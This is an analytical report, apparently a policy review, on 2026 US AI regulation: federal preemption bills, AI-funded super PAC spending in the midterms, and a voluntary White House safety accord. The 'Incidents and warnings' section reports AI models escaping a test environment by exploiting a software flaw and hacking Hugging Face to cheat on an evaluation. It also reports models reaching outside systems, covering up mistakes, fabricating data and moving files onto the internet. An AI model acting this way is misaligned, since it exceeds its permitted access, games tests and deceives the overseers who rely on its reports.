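The most serious attempt offered federal duties in return for preemption. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, said that it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by making similar duties national. State attorneys general could help enforce those duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three laws. Both descriptions can be right, because the draft would have replaced the state laws with a federal version.

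Many people who opposed the moratorium also opposed this bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. ARI ran its advertisements against Trahan.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It has three tiers of duties, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

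- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor every year. This tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
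- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". While the yearly auditor checks whether a developer follows its plan, this organisation judges whether the plan is good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as "good enough" if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It also lets the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first suspension order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Fines for defying an order can reach $10 million a day.

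The main changes between June and July went in both directions.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of whether developers follow their plans | Every six months | Every year |
| Who needs a licensed organisation to judge their safeguards | Every large developer | Only very large developers |
| State rules it would block | Rules on how companies develop models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
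| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Not included |

The bill as introduced would block state rules indefinitely, but the loss of the time limit is easy to miss. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia was still criticising a three-year provision in December.

Advocates' complaints about the June draft probably explain some of the narrowing, and the sponsors have said they reworked the draft after feedback. Events also mattered. In the announcement from Lori Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's tests that week.

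### Nine organisations in favour

On July 28, Lori Trahan's office published *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release quoting praise from people at nine organisations: the Institute for Law & AI, Fathom, the Alliance for a Better Future, Secure AI Now, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Encode, the Carnegie Endowment, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Canary Institute for AI Policy. The release makes them sound more united than they were.

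Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but wanted some flaws fixed. Encode's Nathan Calvin said only that it was "meaningfully better" than the June draft and that important issues remained. AVERI asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Carnegie quotation came from Anton Leicht, a fellow there.

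Fathom and AVERI both work on independent checking of AI, and the bill would create a market with guaranteed customers for it. This gives them a stake in the bill, though it doesn't make their views insincere. Encode had a reason to oppose the bill, which would override a Californian law that Encode helped to pass. Its qualified praise therefore suggests that it thought the federal duties were worth having.

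CCIA was not on the list. Nor was ARI, which published its objections as *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

### Audits in exchange for preemption

The July bill would constrain developers more than the California and New York laws do. Unlike those laws, it would require outside audits and let officials stop a model. It would also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which California's SB 53 does not. It counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 apparently did not cover.

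The bill would still protect developers in some ways. According to ARI, it would block state laws immediately but give large developers a year to publish frameworks and arrange their first audits. ARI also expects the market for independent assessment to take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could have fewer duties than they have now. AVERI's proposal to delay preemption would solve this, and it is hard to see a good public reason to reject it.

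A second gap could grow over time. The federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could raise but not lower, but the ban on state duties covers developers of any AI model. If better algorithms make a model below the threshold dangerous, its developer would have no duties under the bill, and states could not impose any on the same subjects.

The bill would also stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would leave the decision with one cabinet secretary. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules but could not strengthen them if Commerce wrote weak ones.

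Whether the trade shields developers overall depends on what states would do without it. Judging by the record before July 2026, they would probably have struggled to pass laws requiring audits or allowing a halt to development. The Hugging Face hack made stronger state laws more likely, which makes permanent preemption more valuable to developers. The July bill looks likely to constrain developers at first but could later shield them, especially if Congress then loses interest.

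Trahan has since proposed removing much of that protection. On November 19, Trahan's office released an outline that switches to floor preemption, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text is not yet public (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to Politico reporting summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

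The timing suggests that this was a result of the election, although groups that criticised the July bill could claim it as a victory. Trahan published the outline about two weeks after Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, which made keeping Republican support less important for getting a bill through the House.

Floor preemption would give companies little reason to support the bill, because they would get federal audits and could still face stricter rules in California. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A law that requires faster reporting but sets smaller fines, for example, could be hard to classify.

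At a panel on December 1, Schruers said the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". He also wanted lawmakers to define what an AI audit would measure before requiring one. Butler said a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard, with ordinary legal rules to settle direct conflicts. Keith reports that Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a broad AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect a president to sign one in that time.

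## Spending by AI groups in the 2026 US elections

While Congress was debating preemption, two networks of super PACs were trying to influence who would be elected to the next Congress. Leading the Future wanted members who would replace state AI laws with light federal rules, and Public First wanted members who would support stronger rules. Both networks backed candidates who won, but most of those candidates might have won without their help.

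### Two networks and a newcomer

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. One arm, Think Big, spends on Democratic races and another, American Mission, on Republican ones. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the network's mission is to oppose policies that hold back AI "and those who support that agenda".

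Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* explains that both groups advertise on subjects voters already care about, often without mentioning AI or cryptocurrency.

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for Public First's creation. The network has three super PACs and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which received Anthropic's $40 million. Anthropic (2026) says that nobody may use this money to influence any candidate's election. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, most news outlets had assumed the opposite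 until Transformer asked the company about it.

The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit of this kind generally has to keep election work below half of its spending. Anthropic's money can pay for the rest, which frees other donors' money for election work.

Some of those other donors are public, including Amodei, who gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC. But the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that it had passed on at least $5.5 million from people it would not identify. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Keeping donors anonymous is awkward for a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more open. Leading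 the Future's super PAC names its donors, but Build American AI does not.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June 2026, has money from tech workers and teachers' unions. It tries to defeat candidates backed by the AI industry, so that accepting the industry's support becomes a liability.

### Why the totals disagree

Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its election filings show about $76 million raised by October 14, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Donors had probably promised much of the difference but not paid it.

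| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raised or promised, by its own account | over $140 million (April) | over $80 million (June) |
| Total spending reported after the election | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates in one tally of filings | $27.9 million, with allies | $44.4 million, with allies |

The June figure comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the post-election totals from NDTV Profit, and the tally of filings from Gage.

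The $54 million figure for Leading the Future's spending is believable, because the group raised about $76 million and had just over $20 million left, so it spent roughly $55 million. The $27.9 million figure looks too low. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network spent $27.4 million on primaries alone. The network also spent about $10 million on the general election. That leaves around $17 million, which probably went to staff, polling, state races and affiliated groups.

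By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. Adding that $47 million to what those committees then spent on advertisements counts the same dollars twice. The final recipients are also hard to trace because the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports. A watchdog alleges that this routing breaks disclosure rules.

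Public First's $63 million may include spending on public education and grants to other groups, neither of which would appear in the tally. By either measure, the side that wanted more regulation spent more on the elections, although Leading the Future started with far more money.

### What a useless super PAC would have won

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 (85%) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17, and 10 (59%) won.

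The example below shows how little these rates prove. It assumes that money has no effect and that a candidate has a 95% chance of winning in a safe seat and a 50% chance in a close race. The numbers of seats are invented.

| Group whose money does nothing | Safe seats | Close races | Expected wins | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly backs safe seats | 40 | 8 | 42 of 48 | 88% |
| Mostly backs close races | 5 | 12 | 10.75 of 17 | 63% |

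Both records look much like the real ones. In the general election, Leading the Future favoured safe seats, and Gage found that it lost all three competitive races it entered.

White's *Election results* examined primary spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their spending was on the winning side, because they spent more per seat, on average, where they lost.

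The national swing to the Democrats further distorts the groups' win rates. Democrats gained nine Senate seats and now hold 260 House seats, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. Suppose a swing like this gives Democrats an 80% chance of winning each close race. A group whose spending has no effect would then average eight wins if it backed ten Democrats in close races, and two if it backed ten Republicans.

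A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than money from either Public First or Leading the Future. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and the Democrats it backed won while most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it supported Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Democrat Jared Moskowitz. Leading the Future had supported Moskowitz in the primary.

All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, as did all six targets of Tomorrow Together, another new group. Gage combines these as "11 for 11", but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the groups targeted ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The swing against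 Republicans can't explain his defeat, but he may have had other problems.

A better test would compare each candidate's result with what polls and the district's voting history predicted before the spending began. It would then compare that gap with the gap for similar candidates from the same party who got no help.

### Did the money defeat Alex Bores?

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was the only candidate Leading the Future had openly opposed by his June primary. The group spent about $8 million against him in Manhattan's 12th district, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Other committees brought the total supporting him to more than $19 million, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He lost to Micah Lasher, about 35% to 39%.

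Lasher was the favourite from the start. Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the district's long-serving representative, endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent.

Bores's position also improved during the attacks. On the betting market Kalshi, his chance of winning was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 and 31% on the day before the vote. An April poll had him nine points behind. The May polls had him at most four points behind, and some had him ahead. This is evidence against the idea that the attacks caused his defeat, though he might have risen further without them.

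The attacks also helped him in some ways, by turning a local primary into a national story and bringing in donors. The advertisements were mostly about his old job at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration enforcement, so voters they persuaded were not necessarily rejecting AI regulation.

Leading the Future's money decided the race only if it worsened Bores's margin against Lasher by at least four points, after subtracting whatever he gained from the publicity and extra donations. If all the lost votes went to Lasher, about two voters in every hundred would have had to switch. The best evidence would come from an experiment. If the network had withheld its mailings and text messages from a random sample of voters, a survey could have compared them with the rest. The next best evidence would be repeated interviews with the same voters, especially if those who abandoned Bores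 mentioned Palantir. Without such evidence, it is unclear whether the attacks decided the race, made no difference or helped Bores.

The effect of Public First's spending is just as hard to judge. Bores lost despite having more outside support from AI groups than any other candidate, but he might have lost by ten points without it.

Leading the Future would have gained little in this seat even if its attack had decided the race. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lasher said on election night he would not take his cues from either AI company, and that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Congress did miss out on a specialist who had already got an AI law passed.

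### Two authors of state laws reach Congress

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, won House seats in November with Public First's support. The Public First network gave $3 million to a separate super PAC that backed Wiener.

The national swing doesn't explain Wiener's victory, because a Democrat would almost certainly have held his San Francisco seat in any year. But his prominence as a state senator may have helped him win. The swing could easily explain Rutinel's win in a closely divided Colorado district, though he made his record on AI central to his campaign. Either way, the House will have two members who know how companies fight an AI bill clause by clause.

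### Deterrence and backlash

A super PAC that changes no election results can still influence legislators if they avoid its issue for fear of being targeted next. Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians".

There was some early evidence that politicians feared the industry's spending. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared" of another Fairshake, the group that had spent $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. An anonymous source said much the same about Governor Hochul while she was rewriting the RAISE Act. Both sources opposed the industry's position, though, and had reasons to portray it as a bully.

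Money can also make legislators more willing to support AI regulation. While people still believed that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements, Public First looked like a match for Leading the Future. Transformer suggests that this made it politically safer to support stronger rules. If so, money that could not legally be spent on campaign advertisements may still have influenced legislators.

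By the autumn there were more signs of backlash against this spending than of fear of it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a month after Bores lost. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, publicly supported state AI rules even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway regretted donating. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brown, whose defeat two years earlier was Fairshake's most famous victory, won back a Senate seat in November.

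Deterrence is harder to observe than backlash because it consists mostly of bills that nobody introduces. Researchers could check whether members in vulnerable seats dropped AI bills or withdrew support for them after June. They would also have to account for the Hugging Face hack in July, which gave legislators a new reason to act after Bores's defeat had made caution more attractive.

Both networks then largely withdrew from the general election. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In July, Carson had told CNBC that Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races, about three times the number of congressional candidates it ended up backing.

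Leading the Future says that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and shape the candidate's approach to AI. That explanation is reasonable, but campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The network's largest late expenditure, $4.8 million to back Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, supports the experts' account. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

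Voters who are angry about AI may not want rules for frontier AI. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In an earlier Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues. Concern probably grew between the two polls, but the exit poll also covered data centres, which people blame for higher electricity bills. A voter who wants to stop a data centre may have no opinion about safety frameworks.

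Leading the Future can still get some of what it wants from the new Congress. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans will have about 44 seats, more than enough to block most bills, so friendly members could help weaken or stop regulation. But the same rule makes preemption harder, because Congress also has to pass a law to override the states.

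### Two readings of Anthropic's money

In February, Anthropic (2026) said that the rules it was supporting would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". In July it went further and called for governments to have a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic makes such models, so on this reading it is paying for limits on its own business.

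Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, and describes all of it as an effort to get the policies the donors prefer.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to want what Public First wants. The usual accusation of regulatory capture is that rules matching Anthropic's own practices cost it less than its competitors. That accusation could extend to limits on releases, since Anthropic had already limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Those measures would hurt Chinese competitors and make Anthropic's products harder to copy.

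Kovacevich also holds Anthropic partly responsible for the spending fight, because he doubts that Leading the Future would exist if Anthropic had not pushed for AI laws. He is not neutral, since his association opposed SB 53, but his account is compatible with Carson's. Anthropic's lobbying may have provoked Leading the Future, which then provoked Public First.

Anthropic's donations fit both readings. Its response to a bill that included a power to block model releases would be better evidence, because that power would often apply first to the company with the most capable model.

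## The White House's voluntary safety accord of 2026

Five weeks before the 2026 elections, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page safety agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) commits the companies to monitor their models and bring in outside auditors, but sets no penalty if they don't. Senators were trying to write a binding law that same month. If voluntary schemes displace law, as AI Now and other critics argue, this accord is one of the most likely examples.

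### An order withdrawn, then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared the model with the US government and selected technology and financial companies. The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, as Kahn reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Officials were already deciding, without a published rule, who could use the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable but got less scrutiny.

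They then began work on a more regular process. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was considering an order on vetting new models and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies were cooperating, partly "to avoid more draconian steps". The shield argument predicts this motive, but here the companies were acting for themselves rather than through policy organisations.

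Some officials had wanted more than a voluntary accord. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

Under the draft order that leaked in May, a developer could ask the government whether a model's hacking skills made it a "covered frontier model". If they did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. All of this was voluntary, and the draft included a disclaimer against compulsory licensing. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered the draft about as modest as a federal policy on frontier AI could be.

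Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, roughly three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. He had received calls with objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, Sacks had earlier signalled to officials that he could accept the draft. He then warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice. Trump told reporters he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

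The evidence that these calls stopped the signing is strong. The calls came within hours of the cancellation, Trump gave much the same reason in public, and his own staff had expected him to sign. Its main weakness is that the officials who described the calls were anonymous, and Sacks had just embarrassed them.

But the calls achieved much less than they seemed to at the time. On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) noted that the main change was that the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks may have won the battle but "lost the war".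 The three callers can't take all the credit even for the shorter period, because other companies had been pushing for a 14-day period.

Many news reports also described the 30-day period incorrectly. According to Just Security, it runs before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, not before public release. Those partners might then have exclusive access to the model indefinitely.

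The June order moved policy slightly towards constraint compared with having no rule at all, but it was mild compared with what the White House had already done to Anthropic. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft partly because, without it, the government would keep getting access through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

### Incidents and warnings

The next problem came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported on July 21 that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. According to an update from OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access but escaped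 through a previously unknown flaw they found in Artifactory, a program for storing software components. The June order tied government access to a developer's release plans, so it offered little protection against an accident of this kind.

Anthropic then reported several cases in which Claude models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. On September 16 OpenAI described six instances of worrying behaviour, in which models covered up mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet. The company later said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it did not consider these interactions to be breaches.

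Three days before the accord, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) adds that most were not known to have caused tangible harm. The total mixes trivial cases with serious ones, but it made the Hugging Face hack look less like a freak accident.

Alarm about AI peaked in September. In the second week, researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Two days later, Trump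 called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

AI-related shares fell around the world that Monday. Investors may have taken the prospect of a slowdown seriously, but they had also just heard the industry's leaders call their own products dangerous. The fall therefore can't show how likely investors thought a new law was.

### The Senate's duty of care

The Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had introduced an AI safety bill in 2023 and were now revising it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report from September 11, describes their main idea as a "duty of care", under which developers would have to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe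 models, and companies to be able to challenge those decisions in federal court.

Four days later, Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. It was unclear what would count as reasonable. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, a trade much like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

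Congress's bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill were in trouble before the White House offered an alternative. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. On September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the elections "essentially shut". The House had one week of work left before its recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson did not want to rush.

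Other senators tried unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless somebody objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, used it on September 16 for a bill requiring advanced models to have an emergency "kill switch". According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that the rule was so broad that it might cover medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

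On September 29, the day of the accord, Cruz blocked Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in the same way, as Belmore reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Because one objection is enough to block a bill this way, neither defeat shows how many senators would have voted for the bills.

### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed the accord with Trump after a lunch at the White House. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits" at length:

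1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work as intended.
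4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks criticised the accord's wording. It says the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the companies also declare themselves "committed to doing this", though the accord lets them decide what that means. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

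The third layer has a larger gap. An auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" does not have to judge whether they were designed to be strong enough, so a company with weak controls could pass. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap for the largest developers.

The second layer works only if managers listen to their own safety staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

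The accord also adds less to some companies' commitments than to others'. Four of the six had already accepted similar outside scrutiny under the EU's Code of Practice. Meta had refused to sign the Code, so the accord probably adds the most to Meta's commitments. The accord goes further than the laws of California and New York in one respect, because legislators in both states had dropped compulsory outside audits. It is less detailed than the voluntary commitments of 2023.

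On December 3 the administration and the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
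- Its board committee "will aim" to meet by the same January date to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But missing a deadline carries no penalty, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing about enforcing the accord in the plans for Trump's new AI task force. A company that lied about its audits might still face a claim under ordinary consumer law.

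| Text | What it asks of developers | Could the government block a release? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order | Optional government access, for up to 90 days | No | Trump withdrew it |
| June order | Optional government access, for up to 30 days | No | Trump signed it |
| Senate proposal | Reasonable precautions against catastrophe, with proof on request | Yes, subject to the courts, if negotiators had their way | Talks stalled |
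| September accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No | Six companies signed it |

### Did the accord displace a law?

To be a realistic alternative, the Senate proposal needed committed sponsors, enough votes and a willing president. It clearly had committed sponsors. They included the chair of the relevant committee, a senior Democrat and Majority Leader Thune, who had publicly argued that Congress could set guardrails without harming America's lead. It is impossible to tell whether the proposal had enough votes, because the negotiators never agreed on a text.

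It fell short on the third. On September 14 Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

Timing is even better evidence, because the signing can't have caused a stall that came before it. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published at 4:43 a.m. on September 29, hours before the White House lunch, reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. Senators may have guessed that the White House was planning something and relaxed, but their disagreements were already visible on September 11.

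The accord therefore probably did not take the place of a law that would otherwise have passed in 2026. If a binding law would have had, say, a 5% chance of passing by January without the accord, the accord can't have lowered that chance by more than five percentage points. Both the accord and the opposition to a law came from Trump, so removing the accord would not have removed the main obstacle.

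Trump's opposition in September may have been less firm than it sounded, since he had reversed himself on the June order within twelve days. Without the accord, he would have gone into the elections with no response to a month of alarming news, and he might have accepted a narrow bill.

Antitrust law makes the companies' motives harder to judge. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, and only Congress could reliably exempt them. Amodei and Altman would need such an exemption to slow down together, and the accord could not give them one. Asking Congress for one would be evidence against the idea that they signed to avoid legislation, though a sceptic could reply that large companies have always liked the idea of legal permission to coordinate.

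The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which commits nobody to anything. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks celebrated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both readings fit the text.

Supporters of a strong law may face a greater risk later. If Congress writes the four layers into law, it will have a text that six companies have already accepted, with no power to block a model and no government auditors. Governor Hochul used California's SB 53 in much the same way to weaken New York's bill. There is some sign that the White House has little interest in new laws, since the task force did not discuss them at its first meeting, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. But members of Congress have not lost interest so far, and Lori Trahan's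 November outline would demand more of developers than the July bill did.

### Incidents, executives and public alarm

Mythos is the best-supported cause of the May and June orders. After spending its first year undoing Biden's AI policy, the administration began drafting an order within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. The content of the orders also supports this, because both texts cover models only for their hacking ability and don't mention biological weapons or loss of control, which safety groups had been warning about for years. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* adds that the June order gave no role to CAISI, which already tested models for safety.

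The summer's incidents clearly affected the accord's wording, since its first layer includes a promise that models won't hack other systems. They also affected legislators. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" as a reason to vote on their bill for federal testing, in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the hack was not enough to produce it at once.

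In September, people inside the companies began saying publicly how worried they were. The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay. The executives who wanted a slower pace did not get one. The accord they signed is much closer to the position of Zuckerberg and Huang, who preferred safeguards that let development continue. The executives had the access needed to shape the accord, but published accounts don't establish who drafted it.

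Public alarm is hard to separate from the incidents and warnings that caused it. Trump had a reason to respond to that alarm because elections were so near. A Future of Life Institute (FLI) poll in May had found that 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security, though the poll deserves some caution because FLI campaigns for that power. The accord did not give the government the power these voters wanted it to have.

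### What the policy organisations did

Outside organisations were active throughout, but there is much more evidence that they agreed with parts of the policy than that they influenced it.

| Step | What organisations did | Access or agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| May draft order | Humans First organised a letter for compulsory testing and approval; the Abundance Institute questioned the practicality of reviews | Public positions only |
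| June order | FLI called it a good step but "not enough" | Partial agreement |
| Summer incidents | METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face hack | Access to OpenAI |
| Senate talks | At least one lobbyist took part | Access, but the lobbyist's employer is unknown |
| September accord | Several groups had already called for outside audits | Agreement only |

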